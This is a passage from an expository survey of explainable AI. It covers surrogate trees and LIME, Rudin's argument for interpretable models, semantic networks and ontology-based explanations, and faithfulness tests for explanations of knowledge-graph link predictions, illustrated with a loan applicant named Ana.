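A surrogate can also copy the network only for inputs similar to the one being explained. The best-known method, LIME, usually fits a weighted sum instead of a tree. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) illustrates it with a photo that an image network labels "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. LIME divides the photo into 11 segments and blanks out random segments to make many variants. It runs the network on each variant, then fits a formula in which every visible segment adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The fit gives the most weight to variants close to the original photo.

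In this example, the segments' effects don't simply add up. LIME scored the two most important segments 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first visible, the network still gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%, and revealing the second raised it to just 81%.

Sokol and Flach's method, LIMEtree, fits a small tree that branches on whether a given image segment is visible. Such a tree can represent a segment that matters only when another is hidden. It can also match the network perfectly under certain conditions. Eleven segments allow only 2,048 combinations of visible and hidden segments, so a large enough tree could have a separate leaf for each, but it would be hard to read.

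Even a perfect match would apply only to altered versions of one photo, and it would depend on how the method hides the segments. Sokol and Flach got the 77% for "Eskimo dog" by leaving only the top segment visible and filling each of the others with its average colour. When they used solid black instead, the network's leading answers were "Siberian husky" at 59% and "chihuahua" at 17%.

### What 92% fidelity leaves open

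A tree with 92% fidelity disagrees with the network in 8 cases out of 100, and those may be the cases that matter most. Suppose the network refuses 100 of 1,000 loan applicants. A tree that grants every loan would have 90% fidelity but explain none of the refusals. A tree with 92% fidelity would disagree with the network on 80 applicants, all of whom could be people the network refused. The bank would then have a wrong explanation for most of its refusals, so it should report fidelity for refusals separately.

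For the other 92 cases, the tree may still use different reasons from the network. For example, the ten diabetes trees all came from one model, yet about a third of their nodes differed even with 20,000 generated cases. Some of these differences may affect only the order of the tests, but a patient given two of the trees could read two different explanations of the same prediction.

A surrogate that closely matches its network can also predict the real outcome much less accurately than the network does. For medical insurance costs, the linear surrogate in *Faithful to What?* matched its network with a score ($R^2$) of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Against the real costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67, while a linear model trained directly on the data reached 0.78. The size of the gap between the two linear models is surprising, because the best linear copy of an accurate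 network should be close to the best linear model of the data. Some of the gap may come from how the surrogate was fitted.

A second experiment, on Californian house prices, shows more clearly that a fidelity score can miss differences in accuracy between a surrogate and its network. The network learned from districts with middling incomes. Its surrogate matched it about equally well in those districts and in the richest ones, with a fidelity score of roughly 0.65. Yet the surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle-income districts and more accurately in the richest.

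These surrogates were linear models. Trepan's trees had the opposite result and beat trees trained on the real outcomes. Newer evidence on trees is mixed. *MotherTree* (Wang and Johansson, 2026) compared ways of growing small trees on 64 classification tasks, including training them on answers from TabPFN, a large neural network for tables of data. With at most 100 training cases, using TabPFN's answers helped little. With 1,000, CART trees trained on them ranked first among the single-tree methods. Training a tree on a network's answers can therefore help, depending on the task and the amount of data.

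### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin thinks that a bank deciding on loans should not need a surrogate. She objects that surrogates can be wrong or rely on different features from the original model, and argues that opaque models often lack the large advantage in accuracy that would make these faults matter less. When the data consist of meaningful features such as income and prior offences, simple models tend to do about as well once the data are carefully prepared. Her example from criminal justice is a model with three rules about age and past crimes, which predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS.

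Interpretability can improve accuracy, because people can see what is wrong with a model and fix the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to much larger improvements.

Opaque models also cause practical problems that a surrogate does not solve. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of assessments will contain an error. A judge who can't see that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime may not know to consider it separately. If something goes wrong, engineers have to troubleshoot both the model and its explanation. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" because they show trends in a model's outputs, not how the model calculates them.

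Her argument is strongest where a small model really does match a large one, and this varies. Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, a paper that Rudin co-authored, compared single trees with XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting. On 6 of 17 datasets, the single tree came within one percentage point of XGBoost or beat it. On another 6, it was more than two points behind:

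| Dataset | Single tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit (Heloc) | 70.5% | 71.2% |
| Bank | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| Californian housing | 88.9% | 91.0% |
| Spam email | 92.5% | 95.3% |
| Wine | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| Rl | 76.1% | 82.8% |

According to the paper, simple models perform about as well as complicated ones mainly when the data are noisy. If much of the outcome can't be predicted from the available features, a complicated model can't improve much on a simple one. Credit data seem to be noisy in this way. For home equity credit, the performance gap between simple and complicated models is smaller than the measurement uncertainty, so a lender with similar data would have little reason to prefer an opaque model.

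Where a gap remains, Heile and colleagues propose a compromise. A small tree decides the cases it can handle and passes the rest to a second tree, which passes its own hard cases to XGBoost. With at most a quarter of cases reaching XGBoost, this system achieved 91.0% on the housing data, the same as XGBoost alone. On the Rl dataset it reached only 79.7%. When a tree decides a case, its path is a faithful record of the decision, which a surrogate cannot provide. Cases that reach XGBoost, which might include Ana's, still get no readable explanation.

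In *MotherTree*, Wang and Johansson trained a neural network on artificial datasets to produce a complete decision tree from a new dataset in one pass. The tree then makes the predictions without the network, so it doesn't have to match the network's reasoning. After further tuning, these trees performed best of the single-tree methods with 100 training cases. According to the paper, combinations of many trees still predict better than any single tree.

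### Images and text

Small trees work best on tables of meaningful features. Rudin accepts that deep learning is far more accurate on images, though she argues that engineers can build some interpretability into the networks. A tree that worked on raw images would have to test the brightness of individual pixels. Each test would be readable but meaningless, and moving a dog in the photo slightly to the left could change all the answers.

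LIMEtree avoids this problem only because another program first divides the photo into segments, and the network still does the recognising. The BERT trees are small because the researchers similarly reduced language to three choices in one fixed sentence. None of these trees could replace the model it describes. For such tasks, Rudin's preferred alternative would have to be an interpretable model other than a small tree.

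### A copy as a tool for auditing

An imperfect surrogate can still help someone find a fault in a model. Bastani and colleagues trained a random forest on patients' records to predict diabetes risk, then extracted a decision tree from it. The tree classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had one of several unrelated diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection. A physician knew of no medical reason for this but suggested that patients with these diagnoses had recently seen a doctor, who may also have advised them on preventing diabetes.

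The researchers then checked the data and found that, among older patients with high cholesterol, those with no previous doctor's visit had a higher risk of diabetes than those with one. They also confirmed that the forest, and not just the tree, contained the suspicious pattern. A clinic that followed the model might therefore withdraw preventive care from people who were at low risk only because they were receiving it.

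Most of Rudin's objections don't rule out this use. The tree was used to decide where to look, and the evidence came from the original model and the data. If the tree had been misleading, it would have wasted some time, whereas a wrong explanation could lead Ana to look for a better-paid job that wouldn't get her the loan. However, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is sound, because the tree may leave out the feature that matters, and a company can choose a surrogate that makes an unfair model look fair.

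### Training a network that a tree can copy

If an ordinary network is hard to copy, engineers can train a different one. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, build on a method from 2018 that adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\sum_{n} \mathcal{L}(y_n, f(x_n; \theta)) + \lambda \, \Omega(\theta)$$

The first term measures the network's errors, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. To calculate $\Omega$, the method trains a tree to copy the network and averages the number of tests each case passes through. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the network towards behaviour that a shorter tree can describe. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, but a small step can abruptly change the shape of the tree. The method therefore uses a second, small network to estimate $\Omega$ from the weights.

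Wu and colleagues argue that a single tree is often too simple to cover all cases. They let experts divide the cases into familiar groups, such as patients who have had surgery and patients who haven't, and they imitate the network with a separate tree in each group. If the penalty were the sum of the path lengths across groups, the network could become trivial in an easy group while staying complicated in a hard one. They therefore penalise mainly the groups with the longest paths, and report simpler trees without a loss of accuracy.

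Schaaf and colleagues use a penalty that takes less computation and doesn't require growing trees during training. It pushes most of the network's weights towards zero, so that each unit depends on few features, and keeps the units in a layer from duplicating each other. Each boundary between the network's answers then tends to depend on a single feature, as in a decision tree. In their tests, small trees copied these networks more closely than they copied networks trained with other penalties, and the networks stayed accurate.

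These methods improve fidelity by changing the network, so they can't explain a network that a bank already uses. They also bring back Rudin's question of why the bank doesn't use the tree instead. The network is worth keeping only if it is more accurate in the cases where the two disagree, which are the cases the tree fails to explain.

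## How do semantic networks and ontologies explain a conclusion?

A semantic network or an ontology explains a conclusion by listing the stored statements from which a program derived it, whereas a decision tree lists the tests a case went through. The statements explain the conclusion only if each has a definite meaning. Many statements in the first semantic networks did not, and modern ontologies grew out of attempts to fix this.

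### Quillian's network of words

In *Semantic Memory*, Quillian (1966) wanted a computer to answer questions that nobody had anticipated when storing the information. An earlier project that stored text word for word could find relevant sentences but generally couldn't infer an answer from them. Quillian instead stored the meaning of each word as links to other words. A trained person built this network mostly by hand, using dictionary definitions and common knowledge; the program didn't learn the links itself.

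The program compared two words by following links outward from both until the two searches met. Given "cry" and "comfort", for example, it found a path from each word to the same point in the network. It then turned the paths into English sentences, so the explanation came directly from the search that produced the answer.

Such a path is only a small part of what the network contains about a word. *Word Concepts* (Quillian, 1967) defines a word's full concept as everything an exhaustive search from that word can reach, plus the relationships among those items. In a well-connected network, that could be most of the network.

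A later report, *Capturing Concepts in a Semantic Net*, proposed the model both as a practical way to store facts and as a theory of human long-term memory that psychologists could test.

### Does human memory work this way?

In 1969 the psychologist Allan Collins and Quillian tested a semantic network model of memory by timing people's answers. Their model stores each fact at the most general level where it holds. "Can sing" belongs with canary, "can fly" with bird, and "has skin" with animal. A canary inherits the last two because a class passes its properties down to everything below it. The search can confirm that a canary can sing without leaving the canary level. It moves up one "is a" link to confirm that a canary can fly, and two to confirm that it has skin.

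If human memory is organised like this, answers should take longer as the number of links grows. Participants read short sentences and pressed one button for true and another for false. According to Baylor University's *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, each extra level added about 75 milliseconds. At that rate, people need about 150 milliseconds longer for "a canary has skin" than for "a canary can sing". The model made predictions only for true sentences, because people can reject a false one in too many ways.

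Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic (2012), in *Semantic Memory Redux*, found similar diagrams of the network in almost all the cognition textbooks they checked, which dated from 1972 to 2010. But other researchers often failed to find the delay, or doubted that inheritance caused it. People may be slower with unfamiliar combinations of words. They may also compare features instead of following links. On that theory, people could confirm "a penguin is an animal" faster than "a penguin is a bird", although "animal" is further up the hierarchy, because penguins are such unusual birds.

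To rule out familiarity, Murphy and colleagues taught people invented material in four experiments. In the first, the hierarchy was hidden in the features of coloured shapes. In the second, people learned nested categories of artificial bugs, and in the third they learned a whole tree of new categories. None of these produced the results the theory predicted. The delay appeared only in the fourth experiment, where people memorised pairs of category names. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can store a hierarchy and draw inferences from it, but find this difficult and avoid it when they can. The researchers accept that people use such inferences when they know nothing else. For example, someone who hears that a friend has bought a "muffelet", a new kind of dog, will assume it has four legs and probably barks.

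A chain of "is a" links can therefore accurately record how a program reached an answer, but its origin in a theory of memory is a weak reason to expect people to find it natural. However, the experiments measured how people retrieve facts, not how well they follow an explanation.

### The trouble with penguins

Inheritance gives wrong conclusions when a class has exceptions. Penguins are birds, so they inherit "can fly". Collins and Quillian dealt with this by storing the exception with the unusual bird. Because the search starts there, it finds "cannot fly" before it reaches the general rule.

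This gives the right answers but makes explanations less secure. Suppose a program concludes that Chilly can fly because Chilly is a bird and birds fly. That explanation is good only if the network holds no exception that applies to Chilly. Shapiro (2004), in *Notes on Default Reasoning*, uses Chilly, a penguin, to show that ordinary logic can't handle such cases. Ordinary logic is monotonic:

$$\text{if } A \vdash \varphi, \text{ then } A \cup B \vdash \varphi$$

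This means that whatever follows from the statements in $A$ still follows after someone adds the statements in $B$. If "Chilly flies" followed before, adding that penguins don't fly leaves that conclusion in place and creates a contradiction. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so one mistaken sentence about penguins in a database could let someone prove both that Ana is eligible for a loan and that she isn't.

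Letting exceptions cancel general statements avoids the contradiction, but Brachman (1985) argues in *I Lied About the Trees, Or, Defaults and Definitions in Knowledge Representation* that it makes composite descriptions impossible, because their meaning should depend on the meanings of their parts. If any property can be cancelled, "a person who has applied for a loan" might describe something that isn't a person or hasn't applied for anything.

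Researchers have since developed many formal systems for reasoning with exceptions. Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz note in *Know Your Exceptions* that people who build such databases find it hard to choose among these systems.

### What does a drawn link mean?

Exceptions were part of a wider problem. In *What's in a Link*, Woods (1975) pointed out that researchers drew links without defining what the links meant. For example, a point linked to "telephone" and "black" might stand for the idea of a black telephone, or it might assert that telephones are black, without showing whether this applies to all telephones or only some. Woods distinguishes structural links, which define what a point stands for, from assertional links, which make a claim about it, although the two look the same on paper.

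Links can also differ in the kind of relation they express. A network might connect John to "6 feet" by a link called "height", and John to Mary by a link called "hit". The first gives the value of an attribute, while the second records something John did. A person sees the difference at once, but Woods argues that the program also has to treat the two links correctly.

Whole sentences can become ambiguous in the same way. In one notation that Woods criticises, "The dog that bit someone had rabies" and "The dog that had rabies bit someone" produce the same diagram, which links one dog to both a biting and a case of rabies. The diagram doesn't show which fact identifies the dog and which is being reported about it.

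Anyone who receives a diagram as an explanation needs to know whether its links define a term or only record facts about it. Suppose the bank shows Ana a point called "insecure applicant" with links to "applicant" and "short employment". If the links define the term, her eight months in the job make her an insecure applicant. If they only record that insecure applicants have short employment, they don't show that Ana is one, because many people with new jobs might be secure. She can't tell from the drawing which meaning the bank's program uses.

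Even "is a", the most basic link, had several meanings. Brachman's *What is-a is and isn't* (1983) catalogued the common ones. "A penguin is a bird" may mean that the set of birds includes all penguins, that penguins resemble a typical bird with some differences allowed, or that the idea of a penguin contains the idea of a bird. Brachman proposed splitting "is a" into these components and building new systems from them.

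### Links as statements about sets

Description logics solve this problem by defining every expression in terms of sets. They descend from KL-ONE, a system that *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Definitional Taxonomies* (Weida, 1991) places in the tradition of semantic networks. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describe research since the late 1970s aimed at networks with a clear meaning and at inference that is sound (it produces only conclusions that follow) and complete (it produces all of them). The networks became much simpler as a result, but older, unsound ones stayed in use, especially in medicine.

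Confalonieri and colleagues use a small description logic called EL for their loan ontology. Its meaning rests on interpretations. An interpretation starts with a collection of things and assigns part of it to each name:

| Expression | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| Ana | one thing |
| Person | a set of things |
| hasApplied | a set of pairs of things |
| ∃hasApplied.Loan | everything that hasApplied pairs with at least one loan |
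| Person ⊓ ∃hasApplied.Loan | everything in both sets |

An ontology contains two kinds of statement. A class statement relates two sets. For example, Person ⊑ PhysicalObject is true when every member of Person is also a member of PhysicalObject. A statement about individuals places one thing in a set, as in Person(Ana), or a pair of things in a relation, as in worksFor(Ana, Delmar Textiles). A conclusion follows from an ontology if it is true in every interpretation that makes all the ontology's statements true.

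Here is a complete derivation from two axioms in the loan ontology:

1. LoanApplicant ⊑ Person ⊓ ∃hasApplied.Loan (every loan applicant is a person who has applied for a loan)
2. Person ⊑ PhysicalObject (every person is a physical object)

Take any interpretation in which both axioms are true, and any member $d$ of the set LoanApplicant. By the first axiom, $d$ is in Person and also in the set of things that have applied for a loan. So $d$ is in Person. By the second axiom, $d$ is in PhysicalObject. Since $d$ could have been any loan applicant, the whole set LoanApplicant lies inside PhysicalObject. The same argument works in every interpretation that satisfies the two axioms, so the conclusion follows:

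$$\text{LoanApplicant} \sqsubseteq \text{PhysicalObject}$$

No step depends on what the words mean to a reader, so the derivation would still be valid if someone replaced "Person" with "X17" throughout.

This notation removes the ambiguity from Woods's telephone example. BlackTelephone ≡ Telephone ⊓ Black defines a class, while Telephone ⊑ Black asserts that all telephones are black. The sign ≡ means the two sets are identical, so one can reason in both directions. With ⊑, the first axiom lets one infer that a loan applicant has applied for a loan, but not the reverse, so the bank needs ≡ to classify Ana as a loan applicant. It also has to record that Ana is a person and that Loan 417 is a loan, because a reasoner, the program that derives conclusions from an ontology, can't assume these facts as people do.

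### The smallest set of axioms

A large ontology can have thousands of axioms, and most have nothing to do with any particular conclusion. The usual explanation is therefore a minimal axiom set, a smallest set of axioms from which the conclusion follows. A set $J$ is minimal for a conclusion $\alpha$ if

$$J \models \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad J' \not\models \alpha \ \text{ for every } J' \subsetneq J$$

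So the axioms in $J$ are enough, but they would no longer be enough if any one of them were missing.

A simple way to find such a set is to start with the whole ontology and remove the axioms one at a time. After each removal, the program uses the reasoner to check whether the conclusion still follows, and puts the axiom back only if it doesn't. This is the same idea as trimming a path in a decision tree by letting one feature vary at a time. The published excerpt of the loan ontology has ten axioms, including "every loan is an abstract object" and several about gender. Ten checks remove eight of them and leave the two in the derivation above. For bigger ontologies, programs usually start from a smaller set of relevant axioms or keep track of the ones the reasoner uses.

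One conclusion can have several minimal axiom sets. In the bank's ontology, Ana has insecure income because she works for a subsidiary of Delmar Group, which is insolvent. Suppose the bank adds an axiom that everyone who has held a job for less than a year has insecure income. Ana has held hers for eight months, so the same conclusion now also follows without any mention of Delmar. If the bank shows her only the first explanation, she might wait for Delmar to recover and then be refused again. The conclusion goes away only if at least one statement in each minimal set stops being true.

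To find the other sets, a program can delete each statement of the first set from the ontology in turn, searching again after each deletion. It repeats this for every new set it finds. But there can be too many sets to list. If a conclusion takes ten steps and either of two statements can support each step, those 20 statements produce $2^{10}$, or 1,024, minimal sets.

A minimal axiom set can still contain irrelevant material. The first loan axiom has two parts, and only "every loan applicant is a person" contributes to the conclusion about physical objects. The part about applying for a loan is included because the ontology's author wrote both in one axiom. Writing the same knowledge as shorter axioms would keep the irrelevant part out of the explanation.

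It can also be hard to understand even if it's short, because it lists the premises without the steps between them. Consider an applicant called Ben:

- Everyone whose debts are all overdue is a high-risk applicant.
- No first-time borrower has any debts.
- Ben is a first-time borrower.

It follows that Ben is a high-risk applicant. He has no debts, so he has none that aren't overdue, and in logic that makes "all his debts are overdue" true. Most people would read these three lines as good news for Ben. The bank presumably meant people who have debts, all of them overdue, but only a reader who knows how logic treats "all" can see the mistake from the explanation.

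### When a missing fact is only unknown

OWL treats an unrecorded fact as unknown rather than false. This open-world assumption follows from the definition of a conclusion as a statement that is true in every interpretation consistent with the ontology. If the ontology contains nothing about Ana's savings, she has savings in some of these interpretations and none in others, so neither conclusion follows.

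People used to ordinary databases may mistake the lack of a conclusion for a negative answer. If the reasoner can't derive that an applicant has insecure income, a clerk might assume the income is secure, even though the bank may just not have entered the employer's name.

An axiom that looks like a requirement can cause a worse mistake. Suppose the bank's ontology includes "every loan applicant has submitted a payslip", and Ana has no payslip on file. The reasoner concludes that she has submitted one that nobody recorded, and it reports no error.

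Names can also be misleading, because two of them may refer to the same thing. Woods discussed the morning star and the evening star, two descriptions of one planet that need separate nodes in a network. OWL also allows one thing to have two names. If an axiom limits everyone to one employer and the records list two for Ana, the reasoner infers that both names refer to the same company rather than reporting an error, unless another statement rules that out.

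Brachman and Levesque (2005) show that reasoning under a closed-world assumption isn't monotonic. If a database contains only $p$, we can conclude "not $q$" because $q$ is missing, but adding $q$ removes that conclusion. An explanation of "not $q$" therefore has to mention that $q$ is absent, and a reader would have to search the database to check this. The same applies to a general rule with exceptions, like the one about Chilly.

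Explanations in OWL don't have this weakness because OWL's logic is monotonic. A minimal axiom set is enough to prove the conclusion, whatever else the ontology contains or anyone later adds to it. Ana could check the reasoning in her explanation without seeing the rest of the bank's data.

### Checking records instead of drawing conclusions

The bank still needs a way to notice missing payslips, and it can use SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, for this. *xpSHACL* (Publio and Labra Gayo, 2025) describes SHACL as a language for validating data, whereas OWL is mainly for defining ontologies and drawing inferences. A SHACL "shape" lists conditions that records must meet, such as at least one payslip for every loan applicant. Ana's record fails this check. Given the sentence "every loan applicant has submitted a payslip", an OWL program can infer that Ana's payslip exists while a SHACL program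 can report that it's missing, so a reader has to know which program is running.

Standard SHACL programs report which record broke which condition, but the reports are short and technical. Some researchers explain a failure with a repair, which is a minimal set of facts to add or delete so that the data would pass. Repairs resemble the contrastive explanations of decision trees. Adding a payslip would repair Ana's record, but so would deleting the fact that she is an applicant, which would not help her. Other researchers generate a full logical proof of the failure, which users can follow only if they know some logic.

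Publio and Labra Gayo's system, xpSHACL, explains failed checks in ordinary language. It first records the condition, the item that broke it and the value that caused the problem. From this it builds a tree that traces the failure through the rules. It then retrieves related material, such as domain rules, parts of the ontology and similar past cases. A large language model turns the tree and this material into an explanation in the user's language, sometimes with suggestions. The system stores the explanations in a knowledge graph and reuses them when the same kind of failure recurs.

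The tree accurately records the check. The language model's text is easier to read but is not guaranteed to match the tree. The model could add a plausible reason that the check did not use, and a user who sees only the text would not notice. Reusing stored explanations keeps them consistent, but it would also repeat such an error. The user should therefore be able to see the tree as well.

### When does the derivation explain the decision?

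If the bank's reasoner made the decision, a derivation from the ontology almost completely explains why the refusal followed. The exception is that a program that finds minimal axiom sets by deletion may return the set about Delmar when the reasoner used the one about Ana's eight months. Either set is enough for the refusal, but only the second describes the steps the reasoner took.

If a neural network refused Ana and someone ran the reasoner afterwards, the derivation would show only that the refusal agrees with the bank's rules, not how the network reached it. Separate evidence about the model is therefore needed when someone uses an ontology to describe what a network has learned, or attaches a chain of facts to a prediction learned from a graph.

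Valid reasoning also doesn't make the axioms true. If Ana's factory is profitable and finds a new owner within a week, her income was never insecure, whatever the ontology implies. Even the harmless-looking loan ontology has this problem, because companies apply for loans too. If Delmar Textiles applied, the ontology would classify it as a person, and the reasoner would validly derive that the company is a physical object. The minimal axiom set can't show that this conclusion is false, but it narrows the search for the mistake to two axioms.

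## How is a prediction made from a knowledge graph explained?

Suppose the bank's knowledge graph has no record of where Ana works. A program can guess the missing triple from the others, a task called link prediction. The program takes an incomplete triple such as (Ana, works for, ?), scores every possible object and returns the one with the highest score. Researchers also use link prediction to look for new uses of existing drugs. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) expresses these uses as triples of the form (drug, treats, disease).

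Unlike an ontology's conclusions, these guesses don't follow logically from the stored facts. If the bank refuses Ana because of a guessed employer, she needs to know what the guess was based on.

### Facts as points and arrows

Most link predictors represent each entity and relation by a list of numbers, called an embedding. In TransE, one of the earliest and simplest models, an entity is a point and a relation is an arrow. The model scores a triple by how close the subject plus the relation comes to the object:

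$$\text{score}(s, r, o) = -\lVert \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{o} \rVert$$

Suppose the embeddings have only two dimensions, with Ana at (1, 2) and "works for" as the arrow (3, 1). Following the arrow from Ana leads to (4, 3), and the model picks the nearest candidate:

| Possible employer | Position | Distance from (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Delmar Textiles | (4.3, 2.6) | 0.5 |
| Harbour Bakery | (4, 5) | 2 |
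| Norbury Hospital | (1, −1) | 5 |

The program learns these positions during training. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them until recorded triples tend to score higher than false ones, which it makes by replacing the subject or object of a recorded triple.

TransE has trouble when many subjects share an object. If Ana and Ben both worked for Delmar, TransE would have to place them at the same point to fit both facts perfectly. It would then give the same answer for both to every other question, including where they live. Newer models use more complicated formulas. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, compared several models on YAGO3-10, a test graph with over a million training facts. TransE ranked the right answer first 6.6% of the time, compared with 49.9% for a later model called ComplEx.

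People can read the triples in the graph, but Schramm and colleagues note that embeddings become incomprehensible at scale. Even in two dimensions, the coordinates have no meaning of their own. Rotating all the points together by 30 degrees would change their coordinates but not the distances between them, so the model would make the same predictions. Telling Ana that her second coordinate mattered most would therefore explain nothing. A useful explanation has to refer to facts in the graph.

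### A path, a rule or a removal

Suppose the graph records that Ana lives in Norbury and belongs to a textile workers' union, and that Delmar Textiles is in Norbury. One explanation of the predicted link between Ana and Delmar is the path from Ana to Norbury to Delmar. *Interaction Embeddings for Prediction and Explanation in Knowledge Graphs* (2019) describes a method that searches for such paths after the model has made its prediction. The method rates a path as more reliable if the graph contains many similar structures. Rossi and colleagues object that this relies on the structure of the graph rather than the behaviour of the model, because the method uses the model's embeddings only to narrow the search. The path through Norbury would be in the graph even if the model had not used it.

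Another explanation is a rule, such as "people work for companies in their home town". Programs can mine rules from a graph by counting how often patterns hold. If the graph contains 400 pairs of a person and a company in the same town, and the person works for the company in 60 of them, the rule is right 15% of the time. Ana would learn from this that the path is weak evidence.

General rules can miss patterns that involve particular entities. *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2023) gives the example that people of American nationality speak English. A rule that mentions only relations, and not the United States or English, can't express this. Another problem is that a rule mined from recorded facts describes the graph rather than the model, which may have learned something else.

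The most direct test is to delete some facts, retrain the model and see whether its answer changes. Suppose the model switches to Harbour Bakery when Ana's union membership is deleted, but still picks Delmar when her home town is deleted. The path through Norbury is still true, but the model's guess didn't depend on Ana living there. *From Latent to Lucid* (2024) treats explanations based on this kind of test as the faithful ones.

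### Which facts does a prediction depend on?

Rossi and colleagues built a program called Kelpie that looks for such facts. It gives two kinds of explanation:

- A necessary explanation is the smallest set of facts about the subject whose removal, after retraining, changes the model's top answer.
- A sufficient explanation is the smallest set of facts about the subject that, when added to other entities, makes the model give them the same answer.

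Suppose a model predicts that Barack Obama is American. Removing the fact that he was president of the United States may not change the prediction, because the graph also records that he served in Congress. A necessary explanation must include both facts. But the presidency alone may be a sufficient explanation, if adding "president of the USA" to Xi Jinping's facts makes the model predict that Xi is American too.

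Retraining the whole model for every possible set of facts would take too long, so Kelpie tests fewer sets and does less training for each. It first keeps the 20 facts about the subject that connect most closely to the predicted object. To test a set of these facts, it adds two copies of the subject to the trained model, one with all of the subject's facts and one without the set, and trains only the copies' embeddings. If the predicted object ranks much lower for the second copy, Kelpie accepts the set as an explanation. It tries single facts first, then larger sets of up to four.

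Rossi and colleagues tested Kelpie's necessary explanations on 100 correct predictions by ComplEx on YAGO3-10. They deleted the facts in the explanations and retrained the model in full. The model no longer ranked the correct answer first in 96 cases, or in 87 when Kelpie was limited to one fact per prediction. Deleting the facts chosen by an earlier method, CRIAGE, overturned only 5 predictions, so retraining alone can't account for Kelpie's result.

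Explaining a prediction sometimes takes a set of facts. To explain the prediction that the town of Penarth is in Wales, the single-fact methods picked the fact that it is in South Wales. Removing that fact didn't change the prediction, because the graph also placed Penarth in Glamorgan and in the Vale of Glamorgan. Kelpie's explanation included all three facts.

Kelpie searches only facts that mention the subject, so it could never report that Delmar is in Norbury as a reason for the guess about Ana. It identifies the facts that affected the prediction but doesn't show how the arithmetic combined them.

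### Weighing size against effect

Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, argue that these methods all address the same problem, which is to find a set $X$ of triples that is small and has a large effect on the prediction:

$$\text{minimise } |X| \quad \text{and} \quad \text{maximise } \Psi(X)$$

For a necessary explanation, the effect $\Psi$ is how many places the predicted answer drops in the ranking after the explanation's facts are removed and the model is retrained. One explanation is better than another only if it is at least as good in both effect and number of facts, and strictly better in one. If removing one fact lowers the answer by 15 places and removing two lowers it by 30, neither explanation is better, because the first uses fewer facts and the second has a larger effect.

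Sufficient explanations are harder to test. The ideal test would be to train a model on the explanation alone and check that it still makes the prediction, but a handful of triples isn't enough to learn useful embeddings. Kelpie instead adds the facts to other entities, which can give odd results. Suppose a graph links Paris to Île-de-France, Île-de-France to France, and France to Europe. The whole path explains the prediction that Paris is in Europe, but Kelpie can return only the first link because the others don't mention Paris.

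Lonardi and colleagues compared methods for finding necessary explanations on 50 top-ranked predictions by ComplEx. They used FB15k-237, a test graph drawn from the general-purpose knowledge graph Freebase:

| Method | Average number of facts removed | Average drop in rank | Predictions still in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 72% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 80% |
| Kelpie, one fact only | 1 | 0.28 | 78% |
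| AnyBURL Explainer (uses mined rules) | 1 | 0.16 | 86% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 96% |

Kelpie had the largest effect but removed nearly four times as many facts, so by this standard it doesn't beat Data Poisoning. The averages can also mislead. CRIAGE's average is close to the AnyBURL Explainer's only because one of its predictions dropped a long way.

More worryingly, 72% of the predictions survived the removal of facts that Kelpie had identified as necessary. In Rossi and colleagues' own test with the same type of model and the same graph, 41% survived. Kondylakis reran the original experiments in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper* and got similar numbers. But the 72% and 41% figures come from separately trained models and different samples of predictions, and the results seem to depend heavily on such choices.

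Rossi and colleagues suggest that all methods do worse on this graph because some of its answers are easy to predict regardless of the facts about the subject. If most people in a graph were American, for example, a model could predict "American" for anyone, and removing facts about one person would not change the prediction.

### Did the recommender use the path?

Online shops and streaming services can treat recommendation as link prediction, with the user as the subject and a product as the missing object. *Knowledge is Power, Understanding is Impact* (Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues, 2023) studies recommenders that find a path from a product the user already knows to a new one and turn that path into a sentence. A user might read that a film is recommended because it has the same director as one she watched.

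Other recommenders use attention weights to indicate which parts of the graph mattered. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested whether two of these, KGCN and RippleNet, use the graph as such explanations imply. They trained each model with a correct graph, froze it, then corrupted the graph and measured how well the model still predicted people's choices. The scores below are for film recommendations. They measure how reliably a model ranks films that people chose above films they didn't, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

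| Graph given to the trained model | KGCN | RippleNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 96.62 | 97.46 |
| Every relation replaced by an implausible one | 96.50 | 97.45 |
| Every link redirected to another object | 96.24 | 93.42 |
| All but ten links deleted | 90.36 | 90.22 |
| Comparison model without a graph | 91.30 | 91.30 |

The models recommended films about as well as before when the relations were replaced, for example when "directed by" became "written in the language", although an explanation based on the new graph would be nonsense. RippleNet did depend on which things were connected, and it lost about two thirds of its advantage over the model without a graph when the links were redirected. KGCN barely depended on the connections.

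This is strong evidence against reading the relations in a path as the model's reasons. Some paths may still have mattered, because individual recommendations could have changed while the overall score stayed the same. Raman and colleagues found a less consistent pattern in question-answering systems that combine a language model with a graph. Corrupting the graph hurt performance on one set of questions but not on another.

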